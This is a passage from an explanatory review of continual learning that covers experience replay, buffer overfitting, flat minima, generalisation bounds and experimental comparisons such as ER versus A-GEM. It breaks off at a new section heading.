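# Overfitting the Replay Buffer, and Whether Flat Minima Help in Continual Learning

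## Continual learning, replay and the two claims at issue

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks when most of the data from earlier tasks are no longer available. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a system that first learns about cats and dogs, and later about cows and horses. By then the cat and dog pictures may be gone, or retraining on everything may take too much computation. If training continues on only the new pictures, a neural network tends to quickly lose what it learned about cats and dogs, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

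Early researchers did not expect forgetting to be so severe. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hinton and colleagues thought in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that they do not. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

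Replay imitates that mixing by keeping a small store of old examples, the replay buffer, and training on them repeatedly alongside the new data. The first claim at issue is that a network trained so often on so few examples overfits them. The second is that training should favour "flat" solutions, which supposedly generalise better and forget less.

### Why training on the new task erases the old one

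A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, written together as $w$. A loss $\ell(w; x, y)$ measures how far the network's output for an input $x$ lies from the right answer $y$. Training on $n$ examples lowers their average loss, the empirical loss:

$$\hat L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

The population loss $L(w)$, the expected loss on fresh examples from the same source, is the loss that matters in use. Researchers cannot compute it exactly, so they estimate it on a test set not used in training. The difference $L(w) - \hat L(w)$ is the generalisation gap. A network overfits when its empirical loss is low but its population loss is clearly higher.

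Training proceeds in small steps. Each step takes a handful of examples (a batch), computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the batch's loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. This works because a batch drawn evenly from the whole dataset gives, on average, the gradient of the whole dataset. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, write out what changes when tasks come one at a time. The average gradient is a sum over all examples, each weighted by its probability of entering the batch:

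$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g] = \sum_i p_i \, \nabla \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

For every example of an earlier task, $p_i$ is now zero, so these examples no longer contribute to the sum. Training therefore reduces the new task's loss without penalizing updates that raise the loss on earlier tasks.

The goal, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) put it in *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing methods, is one set of weights that minimises the summed population loss of all tasks so far. Without the old data even the empirical version of that sum is out of reach. Replay substitutes a cheaper one. In the notation of Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, each old task $i$ leaves behind a set $M_i$ of $m$ stored examples out of its original $n$, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and training on task $t$ lowers

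$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in M_i} \ell(w; x_j, y_j) \; + \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_j, y_j)$$

where the last term runs over the current task's data. An old task now has three losses worth keeping apart: the loss on its $m$ stored examples, the loss on all $n$ examples it was originally trained on, and the loss on fresh examples. Buffer overfitting means that the loss on the stored examples is low while the loss on fresh examples of the same task is clearly higher.

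### One step of experience replay

Experience replay (ER) is the simplest way to use a buffer, and most of the experiments on buffer overfitting use it or a closely related method. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*. One step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of new examples from the current task, ten in their experiments.
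2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
3. Stack the two batches, compute the gradient of their joint loss, and move the weights once.
4. Offer the new examples to the buffer, which keeps or discards them by a fixed rule.

Two studies that both report "experience replay" can differ several-fold in how heavily they train on each stored example. *TypiCore* (2026) puts a weight $\lambda$ on the buffer batch's loss and $1-\lambda$ on the new batch's. With equal batches and no such weight, the buffer gets half the weight in every step, however many tasks it covers. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) instead adds the buffer to the current dataset and draws batches from the mixture. A buffer of 500 examples combined with 5,000 new ones then makes up about 9 percent of each batch, and this share grows with the buffer.

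Overfitting is a concern because the network sees each image in a small replay buffer far more often than each new image. Split CIFAR, a common test, divides a collection of small photographs in 100 classes into 20 tasks of five classes, with 2,500 training images per task. Chaudhry and colleagues set aside three tasks for tuning and used the other 17, which have 85 classes. Going through one task once, ten new images at a time, takes 250 steps. Each step also draws ten images from the buffer, for a total of 2,500 draws. If the buffer is full and holds 85 images, one per class on average, the network sees each stored image about 29 times during that task alone, compared with once for each new image.

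The number of passes therefore matters a good deal. In single-pass (or online) training, the network trains on each new example once, apart from any replay. In multi-epoch (or offline) training, it makes several complete passes (epochs) through the current task's data before moving on. Ten epochs would raise the 29 repetitions to about 290.

### Which examples the buffer keeps

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniformly random sample of everything seen so far, without knowing in advance how long the stream will be. The first $K$ examples fill the $K$ slots. When the $n$-th example arrives, the procedure picks a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is at most $K$, the new example overwrites the slot with that number; otherwise it is discarded. The new example enters with probability $K/n$. An older one, which was in the buffer with probability $K/(n-1)$, survives this round with probability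 $(n-1)/n$, and the product is again $K/n$, so early and late examples are equally likely to be in the buffer.

A class can end up with no stored examples even when every example has an equal chance of being stored. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, the chance of this happening to a given class is about 37 percent.

A per-class ring buffer avoids this by giving each class a fixed number of slots and keeping that class's most recent examples. Every class stays represented, which matters most when the buffer is tiny. However, slots reserved for future classes are empty early on, and a task's stored examples never change once the task is over, which Chaudhry and colleagues note could make overfitting stronger. Reservoir sampling gradually removes old examples as new ones arrive, though it never replaces them with fresh examples of the same task.

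Reservoir sampling is a general method for sampling from a stream of data. Chaudhry and colleagues took it from a 1985 paper by Jeffrey Vitter and tried it on image classifiers. Researchers now have to decide what to keep for language models too. *SuRe* (2025), for example, compares reservoir sampling with a buffer that favours the text a language model predicts least well.

### What the model is told at test time

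In task-incremental learning, the model receives each input along with the identity of its task. If one task is cats versus dogs and another is cows versus horses, a model shown a cat only has to choose between cat and dog, and it can have a separate output layer for each task. In class-incremental learning, the model doesn't receive the task identity and must choose among all the classes seen so far. Older papers call these two settings multi-head and single-head evaluation. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same across tasks and only the inputs change, as in benchmarks where each task shows the same ten digits rotated by a different angle.

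The buffer matters more in the class-incremental setting than in the task-incremental one. New data never include cats alongside cows, so training can compare the two only through the buffer, and the boundary between them depends on the few cats stored there. If the network has merely memorised those pictures, we would expect the damage to appear first in this setting, and a task-incremental result may not carry over.

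### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

Most studies start from a table of test accuracies. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$'s test set after training on tasks 1 to $i$. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, $A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} a_{T,j}$ for $T$ tasks. Here it is $(0.62 + 0.76 + 0.87)/3 = 0.75$.

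Forgetting, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) defined it in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compares the final accuracy on a task with the best accuracy the model ever had on it:

$$f_j = \max_{l < T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}$$

Task 1 peaked at 0.84 and ended at 0.62, a drop of 0.22. Task 2 fell by 0.14. The average drop over these two old tasks is 0.18, which excludes the last task because it has had no time to be forgotten.

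*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses a slightly different measure, backward transfer. This is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy right after the task was learned, $a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}$, so forgetting is negative. In the table, it is −0.18 for task 1 and −0.14 for task 2, or −0.16 on average. The two measures differ because task 1 improved for a while during task 2, and only the measure based on the maximum counts the later loss of that gain.

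Other papers define forgetting by loss instead of accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) defines it in its theory as the rise in the first task's loss, $L_1(w_2) - L_1(w_1)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights after the first and second tasks. The paper approximates $L_1$ by the average loss over training examples. A rise in training loss and a fall in test accuracy usually go together, but they can differ, and that possible difference is the point at issue when a model has memorised its replay buffer.

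None of these numbers is enough alone. A model can show no forgetting because it learned nothing new. Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their 2024 chapter that a model with 0 percent accuracy on the first task and 100 percent on the second has the same average accuracy as one with the scores reversed, though the first model has forgotten the first task and the other has failed to learn the second.

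### The loss landscape and flatness

A model's loss on a fixed dataset can be pictured as the altitude of a hilly landscape in which each location is one setting of the weights. Training moves downhill and stops on a valley floor. A flat minimum is a broad valley floor, where a few steps in any direction barely change the altitude, while a sharp minimum is a gorge, where the same few steps lead steeply uphill. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) similarly describes the loss as varying slowly over a relatively large neighbourhood of a flat minimum and rising quickly within a small neighbourhood of a sharp one.

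The picture has two dimensions and a real network may have millions, so a valley can be broad in most directions and steep in a few. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, records this. Near a minimum $w^*$, where the gradient is zero, a small step $d$ changes the loss by roughly

$$L(w^* + d) - L(w^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

Each eigenvalue of $H$ gives the curvature along one direction. A step of length 0.1 in a direction with eigenvalue 2 raises the loss by 0.01. The same step in a direction with eigenvalue 200 raises it by 1, enough to spoil a good classifier. Many papers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, including *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), which also warns that definitions differ between papers. Some others use the largest increase in loss within a small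 distance of the solution.

A loss landscape depends on the dataset, so the old task's full training set, the replay buffer and the new task each have their own. A claim that a solution "is flat" is therefore incomplete without the dataset it refers to.

### The two claims

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato warned in 2017 that minimising the loss on a few stored examples overfits them. This claim about the buffer has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the loss is lower on stored examples than on fresh ones. On the strong reading, this gap lowers accuracy on the old task below what a better use of the same buffer would have achieved. The weak reading could be true without the strong one. A network might memorise its stored examples and still do better on the old task than it would have without replay, so whether the overfitting counts as harmful depends on what the network is compared with.

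The claim about flatness also needs dividing, because flatness might do two separate things.

The usual flat-minima hypothesis is that a flat minimum might improve accuracy on unseen data of the same task. The population loss resembles the empirical loss but does not match it exactly. At a flat minimum, a small shift between the two hardly changes the loss for the same weights, while at a sharp minimum it can raise the loss substantially. This hypothesis concerns a single dataset, not a sequence of tasks.

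A flat minimum might also protect an old task while the weights move. The old task's loss surface stays fixed, but training on the next task changes the weights. The change in the weights between the end of one task and the end of a later one is called the displacement. A displacement of a given size does less harm to the old task if the minimum is flat, at least when the new weights are still close enough for the minimum's shape to matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues make this argument and say that it does not depend on whether flat minima generalise well. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction between generalising from a task's training set to its test set and coping with the change from one task's data to another's.

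Without replay, the accuracy table separates the two effects fairly well. Better generalisation should raise the diagonal entries, which give the accuracy on each task just after it is learned. Protection against forgetting should reduce the drop from the diagonal to the bottom row. With replay, the effects are harder to separate because the network keeps fitting the stored examples long after the task has ended. A smaller drop could mean that flatness preserved the old solution or that it helped the network generalise from the buffer to the rest of the old task, and average accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

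The evidence includes mathematical bounds, which show what could happen under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments vary the buffer, the relation between tasks or the training recipe, and measure memorisation, curvature and forgetting directly. Trials of remedies test whether final scores improve after altering the stored data or using an optimiser designed to find flat regions, such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). These trials are closest to practice, but a remedy may work for a reason other than the one its designers had in mind.

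## Theory: what the loss on a small buffer says about past tasks

Suppose the cat-and-dog task is over and a random 100 of its pictures sit in the buffer. For a network that has never trained on those pictures, they work like a small test set. Their average loss, $\hat L_m(w)$ with $m = 100$, is an unbiased estimate of the population loss $L(w)$: it comes out too high for some random choices of pictures and too low for others, but it is right on average. The error is also modest. If the network's true accuracy is $a$, its accuracy on $m$ random pictures has a standard error of

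$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{m}}$$

which for 100 pictures is at most 5 percentage points.

### Why the estimate becomes optimistic

The estimate becomes biased once training uses the same pictures to choose the weights. If 100 classifiers guess cat or dog at random on the same 100 pictures, each has a true accuracy of 50 percent, but the best will score about 62 percent by luck. That classifier will still average 50 percent on new pictures. Training a network searches through far more than 100 candidates, and it does so by adjusting the weights to fit the stored pictures.

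The general argument takes two steps. Let $\hat w$ be the weights with the lowest loss on the stored examples, and $w^*$ the weights with the lowest population loss. By definition $\hat L_m(\hat w) \le \hat L_m(w^*)$. Averaging over all the random buffers that might have arisen gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat L_m(\hat w)] \;\le\; L(w^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L(\hat w)]$$

On average, then, the fitted weights' loss on the buffer is no higher than the lowest loss any weights could reach on fresh examples, and their own loss on fresh examples is no lower than that. With replay, training lowers the sum of the buffer's loss and the new task's loss, so the inequality holds for the sum but may not hold for each old task. The inequality also gives only the direction of the gap between buffer loss and fresh loss, not its size. A network can fit every stored example perfectly and still do well on fresh ones,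 so this argument supports the weak reading of the overfitting claim but does not settle the strong one.

The stored pictures were ordinary training data before they became replay data. If the network made many passes through 10,000 cat and dog pictures, it has already fitted all of them. When replay begins, the loss on a random 100 of these pictures is a fair estimate of the loss on all 10,000, but an optimistic estimate of the loss on fresh pictures. Replay then keeps training on the 100, while the loss on the other 9,900 can rise. Comparing the loss on stored and discarded pictures therefore isolates the overfitting that replay adds. A comparison with test pictures also includes any earlier overfitting.

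### Why memorised examples contribute little

A stored example that the network has memorised has almost no effect on the weights. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. The network gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, the scores become probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the right class. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

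where the last term is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The gradient is simply the prediction minus the label. If the network gives a stored cat a 99 percent probability of being a cat, the gradient on the cat score is −0.01. A fresh cat that gets only 10 percent would produce a gradient of −0.90, ninety times as large, but the fresh cat is not in the buffer. The gradient for the weights is these differences multiplied by the slopes of the scores, so it shrinks along with them.

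Memorised examples still have some effect on training. If training on cows lowers the stored cat's probability from 99 to 80 percent, its gradient grows to −0.20 and pushes the probability back up. This protects the stored cat, but it helps other cats only to the extent that the same weight change also raises their scores. That may be very little if the network recognises the stored picture by an accidental detail of its background. Giving the buffer ten times more weight doesn't solve this, because a memorised example's gradient is so tiny that it remains small even when multiplied by ten.

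The same thing can happen to the new data. In *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022) made several updates on each incoming batch, drawing a different batch from the buffer each time. After more than about five updates, the loss on the incoming batch was 10 to 100 times lower than the loss on the buffer batches. The new examples then contributed little, so the joint update became similar to training on the buffer alone. In single-pass replay, each new batch appears only once, so its gradient stays large and may keep the network from reaching a solution that suits only the buffer.

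### Counting the repetitions

On Split CIFAR, with 85 stored images, the network saw each stored image about 29 times per task. That number rises with longer tasks. Researchers often split CIFAR-10, a similar collection, into five two-class tasks of about 10,000 new images each. With the same batches, one pass through a task draws about 10,000 images from the buffer. If the buffer holds 100 images, the network sees each of them about 100 times and each new image once.

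With batches of equal size, this ratio is the number of new images divided by the number of stored ones. More passes raise both counts in proportion, to 1,000 and 10 after ten epochs, so the ratio stays the same. A larger buffer or a shorter task lowers it.

### The objective behind experience replay

The same ratio appears in a result that Zhang and colleagues prove about the objective that experience replay (ER) minimises. They assume that each step adds the average gradient of the new batch to the average gradient of the buffer batch, and that reservoir sampling updates the buffer. Let $D$ be the current task's data and $M_0$ the buffer's contents when the task begins. Their Proposition 1 states that a step of ER is, on average, a step of gradient descent on

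$$R_t(w) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(w; x, y) \;+\; \beta_t \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in M_0} \ell(w; x, y)$$

$$\lambda = \frac{|D|}{|M_0|}, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{1}{1 + 2N_{\text{cur}}/N_{\text{past}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{cur}}$ is the number of current-task examples seen so far and $N_{\text{past}}$ the number from all earlier tasks.

The factor $\lambda$ comes from averaging the two batches with equal weight, which gives each example in a small buffer more weight than each example from the current task. The factor $\beta_t$ corrects for the new examples that enter the buffer during the task. After $N_{\text{cur}}$ of them, old tasks hold a share $N_{\text{past}}/(N_{\text{past}}+N_{\text{cur}})$ of the slots. The current task has the remaining slots and the whole new batch, and $\beta_t$ is the old share divided by this current share. $\beta_t$ is 1 when a task begins and, with tasks of equal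 size, falls to $(T-1)/(T+1)$ by the end of task $T$.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective biased, because the ideal objective gives every example seen so far the same weight, whereas ER gives stored examples the weight $\beta_t\lambda$. They argue that this bias adds to the risk of overfitting the buffer, and predict that the risk rises with $\lambda$ and, as $\beta_t$ approaches 1, with the number of tasks.

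The word "bias" covers two different things, as an example shows. With ten tasks of 5,000 examples each and a buffer of 1,000, $\lambda = 5$. During the tenth task, $\beta_t$ falls from 1 to 9/11, and the weight on a stored example falls from 5 to about 4.1. But only these 1,000 examples remain of the 45,000 in the first nine tasks, so each would need a weight of 45 to give the past the influence it would have if all the data were still there.

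| Task being learned | ER's weight on a stored example, from start to end of the task | Weight needed to stand in for all past data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 to 1.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.0 to 3.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 5.0 to 4.1 | 45 |

So ER gives each stored example four to five times the weight of a new one, but still gives the old tasks as a whole only about a tenth of the weight they should have. The network can memorise the stored pictures because they are few and return often, even though the nine old tasks together get no more than half of each update. Lowering the buffer's weight to prevent memorisation would neglect the old tasks even further, and raising it would speed up memorisation. Only more examples, or more varied ones, would ease both problems. $\beta_t$ declines because the buffer evicts old examples and holds a growing share of new ones, but the network still sees each surviving old example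 as often as before.

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of ER with an adjustable balance between the two losses. Across four image datasets and two buffer sizes, the best setting improved final accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and in half of the eight cases it brought no improvement. This suggests that the weight alone was not the main problem. However, they classified test images by comparing them with the average features of each class. This bypasses the network's output layer, where we would expect an imbalance between old and new classes to do much of its damage.

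The evidence for the prediction about $\lambda$ is mixed. With a buffer of 2,000, repeated updates without any other change lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. The exception was CLRS, a set of satellite images, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low $\lambda$ of about 1.12. But $\lambda$ was only 1.25 on their version of CIFAR-100, which has 2,500 images per task, and repeated updates lowered accuracy there. The two datasets differ more in the number of stored examples per class, since the buffer had room for about 80 on CLRS and 20 on CIFAR-100. That number may matter more than $\lambda$ does.

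### Bounds on the generalisation gap

A second line of theory tries to bound how far the loss on the training examples can fall below the population loss. It measures memorisation by the mutual information $I(W; S)$, which is how much one can learn about the training examples $S$ from the final weights $W$. This quantity is zero if training ignores the data and large if the examples can be recovered from the weights.

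Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, consider a buffer $M$ with $l$ random examples from each of $k$ old tasks, combined with $n$ examples $D$ from the current task. They assume that the loss rarely takes extreme values, in a sense set by a constant $\sigma$ (for a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 1/2$ will do). Their first theorem states that

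$$|\text{gap}| \le \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{kl + n}\; I(W; M, D)}$$

The gap is small if the network trains on many examples or if its weights contain little information about them.

Wen and colleagues define the gap in their theorem using the loss over all tasks, weighted equally, and they describe the training loss as an unbiased estimate of that loss. Even for fixed weights, the estimate is unbiased in general only if the buffer is as large as all the past data, $kl = (T-1)n$. In the example with ten tasks and a buffer of 1,000, old examples make up only 17 percent of the training set, although nine of the ten tasks are old. The formula makes more sense as a bound for the mixture of tasks that the network trains on. The theorem also assumes that the final weights are independent of which examples the buffer kept, but replay makes them depend on those examples.

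They prove that the bound is tightest with a single stored example and never gets tighter as the buffer grows. They take this as support for replaying a few examples instead of everything. But a tight bound on the gap doesn't guarantee low loss. With one stored example, the training mixture is almost entirely the new task, and the gap on that mixture can be small even if the model has forgotten everything else.

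The first bound can also be infinite, for instance when the same data always produce the same weights. Wen and colleagues derive others that stay finite. In their setup, each place in the training set has two candidate examples, and a coin flip decides which one the network trains on. The bounds depend on how much information the final weights contain about the flips. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and training drives it to zero, the population loss is at most the average number of bits the weights contain about each flip. If every flip can be recovered from the weights, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. If the weights contain a tenth of a bit per flip, the population loss is at most 0.1. Wen and colleagues report that their bounds follow the measured gap closely on real datasets.

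In August 2026, Gong and colleagues avoided the mismatch between the mixtures by averaging over each task's examples separately, so that every task counts equally however few examples remain. With $m$ stored examples for each old task, their bound has the form

$$|\text{gap}| \le (T-1)\sqrt{2\sigma^2 K} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}\; J}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(T-1)/m + 1/n}$$

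The gap here is in the sum of the tasks' losses. $J$ consists of several information terms, which mainly measure how much the network's later layers depend on the training examples.

The first term applies the optimism argument to the network's internal features. $K$ measures how far the features of stored examples differ from those of fresh examples of the same task. The stored pictures are a random sample, so they don't differ systematically from fresh ones at the input. But the network learned its features partly from the stored pictures, so its later layers may represent stored cats as more typically cat-like than fresh cats. Collecting more data for the new task doesn't remove this difference.

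The second term shows that new data can do little for the old tasks. With ten tasks, 5,000 new examples and about 111 stored examples per old task, $(T-1)/m$ is 0.081 and $1/n$ is 0.0002, so even unlimited new examples would hardly change the sum. The term's rate of decrease therefore depends almost entirely on the number of stored examples, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

Gong and colleagues checked this rate with a linear model on artificial data, where they could calculate the population loss exactly. With eight tasks, the gap levelled off as the new task grew. The gap shrank with buffer size as $m^{-0.443}$, close to the predicted $m^{-0.5}$, though the 95 percent interval (−0.498 to −0.391) narrowly excludes −0.5. At the measured rate, halving the gap takes nearly five times as many stored examples. Across 16 combinations of $m$ and $n$, a straight line in $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$ explained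 97 percent of the variation in the gap.

Increasing the number of tasks from 2 to 16 with $m$ fixed raised the average gap per task from 0.0045 to 0.0156, even though the factor with $N_{\text{eff}}$, averaged in the same way, falls. Gong and colleagues attribute the rise to $K$ and $J$, which are hard to calculate for a real network. The bound is also loose. It gets the shape of the dependence on $m$ and $n$ right, but its value is far too high to predict how much a given network will overfit.

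### Exact answers from linear models

Linear regression allows exact formulas instead of bounds. Each task has its own true weights $w_t^*$, inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the label for an input $x$ is $x^\top w_t^*$, possibly with noise. The model has $p$ weights, more than its number of training examples, so many choices of weights fit all the examples perfectly. Gradient descent ends at the choice nearest to where it started. The error of weights $w$ on task $t$ is the squared distance $\|w - w_t^*\|^2$.

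In such a model, the loss on the buffer is zero after every task, whatever the error on fresh examples, so we cannot use it to measure forgetting. The useful question is whether fitting the stored examples brings the weights closer to the old task's true weights.

Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, answer it for two noise-free tasks with $n$ examples each, $m$ of which remain from the first task while the model learns the second. If the two sets of true weights are equally long, the expected forgetting, meaning the rise in the first task's error, is

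$$F = \frac{n}{p}\left(1 + \frac{m}{p-n-m-1}\right)\|w_1^* - w_2^*\|^2 \;-\; \frac{n}{p-m}\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)\|w_1^*\|^2$$

Storing more examples makes both terms larger. The first term is the harm from interference between tasks that differ, and the second is the benefit of replay. The following values come from the formula with $n = 50$, $p = 150$ and true weights of length 1. Unrelated tasks have true weights at right angles to each other. A negative number means the first task's error went down.

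| Stored examples | Forgetting, identical tasks | Forgetting, unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | −0.24 | 0.50 |
| 50 (all of them) | −0.33 | 1.01 |

When the tasks are unrelated, keeping all the old data more than doubles the forgetting. The model must satisfy 100 equations with 150 weights, and the equations come from two incompatible rules. A model halfway between the two rules would have an error of 0.5 on each task. Fitting all the data exactly instead gives an error of 1.68 on the first task, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

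This is real overfitting, but it depends on a conflict that many image tasks don't have. In the linear model, the same input has one right answer under the first task and another under the second. In image classification, a picture of a cat usually keeps its label when the network is later trained on cows, and one network can classify both correctly. The result fits better where the same inputs need different answers at different times and the model isn't given the current task.

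The formula also predicts that large models forget less and gain less from a buffer. With $p = 1{,}500$ in the same example, forgetting on unrelated tasks is 0.034 without replay and 0.036 with all the old data. But this model has little to forget, because 50 examples are very few for 1,500 weights. After the first task, its error on that task is 0.97, barely below the error from always answering zero.

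Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the trade-off in deep networks by dividing a fixed memory budget between stored images and the network itself. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was highest, at 71.9 percent, when images took up 60 percent of the budget. It was 56.6 percent when images took up nearly all of the budget, leaving room for only a tiny network, and 63.8 percent with no images. This supports the idea that extra storage can help less than extra capacity, but it doesn't separate overfitting from the other reasons a tiny network does badly.

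Interference might also depend on the order of training. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compare the usual concurrent replay, which mixes old and new examples, with a sequential version that finishes the new task first and then retrains on each old task's stored examples in turn. For two tasks with noise level $\sigma$, they prove that sequential replay forgets less exactly when

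$$\frac{\xi_1\|w_1^* - w_2^*\|^2 + \xi_2\sigma^2}{\|w_1^*\|^2} > 1$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are positive constants that depend on the numbers of weights and examples. Concurrent replay is therefore better for similar tasks with little noise, and sequential replay for dissimilar ones. Simulations with five tasks, 500 weights and 24 examples each for the new task and the buffer matched the formulas and showed the same switch.

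The proof assumes that the stored examples are "all fresh", meaning that the model has never trained on them. This rules out the repeated training on stored examples that the overfitting claim is about, so the result covers conflict between tasks but not memorisation.

Deng and colleagues then tested a hybrid on deep networks in the task-incremental setting, replaying the least similar old task at the end and mixing in the others as usual. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, average accuracy rose from 68.0 to 72.3 percent. On a five-task version of Tiny ImageNet with one deliberately corrupted task, forgetting fell from 15.2 to 1.9 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Those figures imply that the hybrid's accuracy on each task just after learning it was about 8 points lower than with concurrent replay, and that this lower initial accuracy accounts for much of the drop in forgetting.

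He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, use a similar model to study how a larger buffer affects the new task. They conclude that it can hamper new learning, and that the error on old tasks can first fall and then rise as the buffer grows. But their formulas are doubtful because they seem to treat replayed examples as coming from the current task. When there are more examples than weights, the formula for forgetting doesn't contain the buffer size. Yet with equal numbers of old and new examples, regression would give weights about halfway between those of the two tasks, so the squared distance to the old task's weights would be about a quarter of what the formula gives.

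The experiments with deep networks are independent of the theory. On CIFAR-100, enlarging the buffer from 2,000 to 10,000 images lowered accuracy on the newest task for five of seven methods. For iCaRL, a well-known replay method, it fell from 84.6 to 80.2 percent. This drop need not mean that replay impaired the learning of new classes, because a network with few old examples tends to assign too many images to the newest classes. That bias raises its accuracy on those classes, and a larger buffer corrects it.

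Linear models leave out most of the reasons to worry about repeating stored examples. Training runs until the fit is exact, so it makes no difference whether training uses a stored example once or a hundred times. The features are fixed and cannot adapt to the stored examples, so the drift that Gong and colleagues describe cannot occur. A deep network may not have fitted its buffer at all after a single pass, and after many epochs it may have built its features around the stored examples.

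## Experiments on whether memorising the buffer harms accuracy

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato warned in 2017 that training on stored examples overfits them, but they called this obvious and did not test it. They compared their own method with five others, none of which was plain experience replay (ER).

Their own method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), uses the buffer only to veto harmful updates. It lowers the new task's loss while trying to keep the loss on each old task's stored examples from rising above its value at the start of the new task. At each step, GEM computes the gradient $g$ for the new batch and a gradient $g_k$ for the stored examples of each old task $k$. If the inner product $\langle g, g_k \rangle$ is negative, a small step to reduce the new loss would raise the loss on task $k$'s stored examples. GEM then replaces $g$ with the closest vector that avoids all such conflicts:

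$$\min_{\tilde g}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|g - \tilde g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde g, g_k \rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for every old task } k$$

Rewriting this problem with one unknown per old task instead of one per weight makes it practical for a network with a million weights.

The sign of the inner product depends on the direction of $g_k$, not its length. Memorised examples, which have almost no effect on the update in ER, can therefore still block a step in GEM. But a model trained with GEM can still overfit the buffer. Its loss on the stored cat examples may fall to zero, and the constraint can hold for them while the loss on other cat examples rises.

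### Training on the buffer directly

Two years later, Chaudhry and colleagues tried training directly on the buffer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had dismissed. They used four benchmarks: Permuted MNIST, in which each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of handwritten digits; Split CIFAR; Split miniImageNet, with 100 classes of photographs; and Split CUB, with 200 kinds of bird. The networks made a single pass through each task's data and received the task's identity at test time. The table gives average accuracy in percent with one stored example per class. A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation because it checks one batch from the buffer instead of every old task.

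| Benchmark | No replay | A-GEM | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 53.5 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| Split CIFAR | 40.6 | 54.9 | 56.2 |
| Split miniImageNet | 34.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Split CUB | 55.7 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Experience replay (ER) beat training without replay by 9 to 17 percentage points. Its lead over A-GEM on Split CIFAR and Split miniImageNet was smaller than the variation between runs, but it grew as the buffer got larger. With 13 examples per class on Split CIFAR, ER with reservoir sampling reached 68.5 percent accuracy and A-GEM reached 63.1 percent.

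Some of this gain may have little to do with remembering. On Split CUB, ER with ten stored examples per class reached 76.5 percent accuracy, compared with 65.6 percent for a reference network with access to all tasks' data throughout. This is probably because one pass over the data leaves a network undertrained, so repeating stored examples supplies training it would have needed anyway. Repetition might help less after many epochs.

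On Split CIFAR with 13 examples per class, the ring buffer scored 64.3 percent and reservoir sampling scored 68.5. The ring buffer might encourage more overfitting, but this difference is poor evidence of it, because the reservoir runs used a learning rate (the factor that scales each update) of 0.1, compared with 0.03 for the ring buffer, and a reservoir also uses all its slots from the start.

### Ten stored digits and a rotated task

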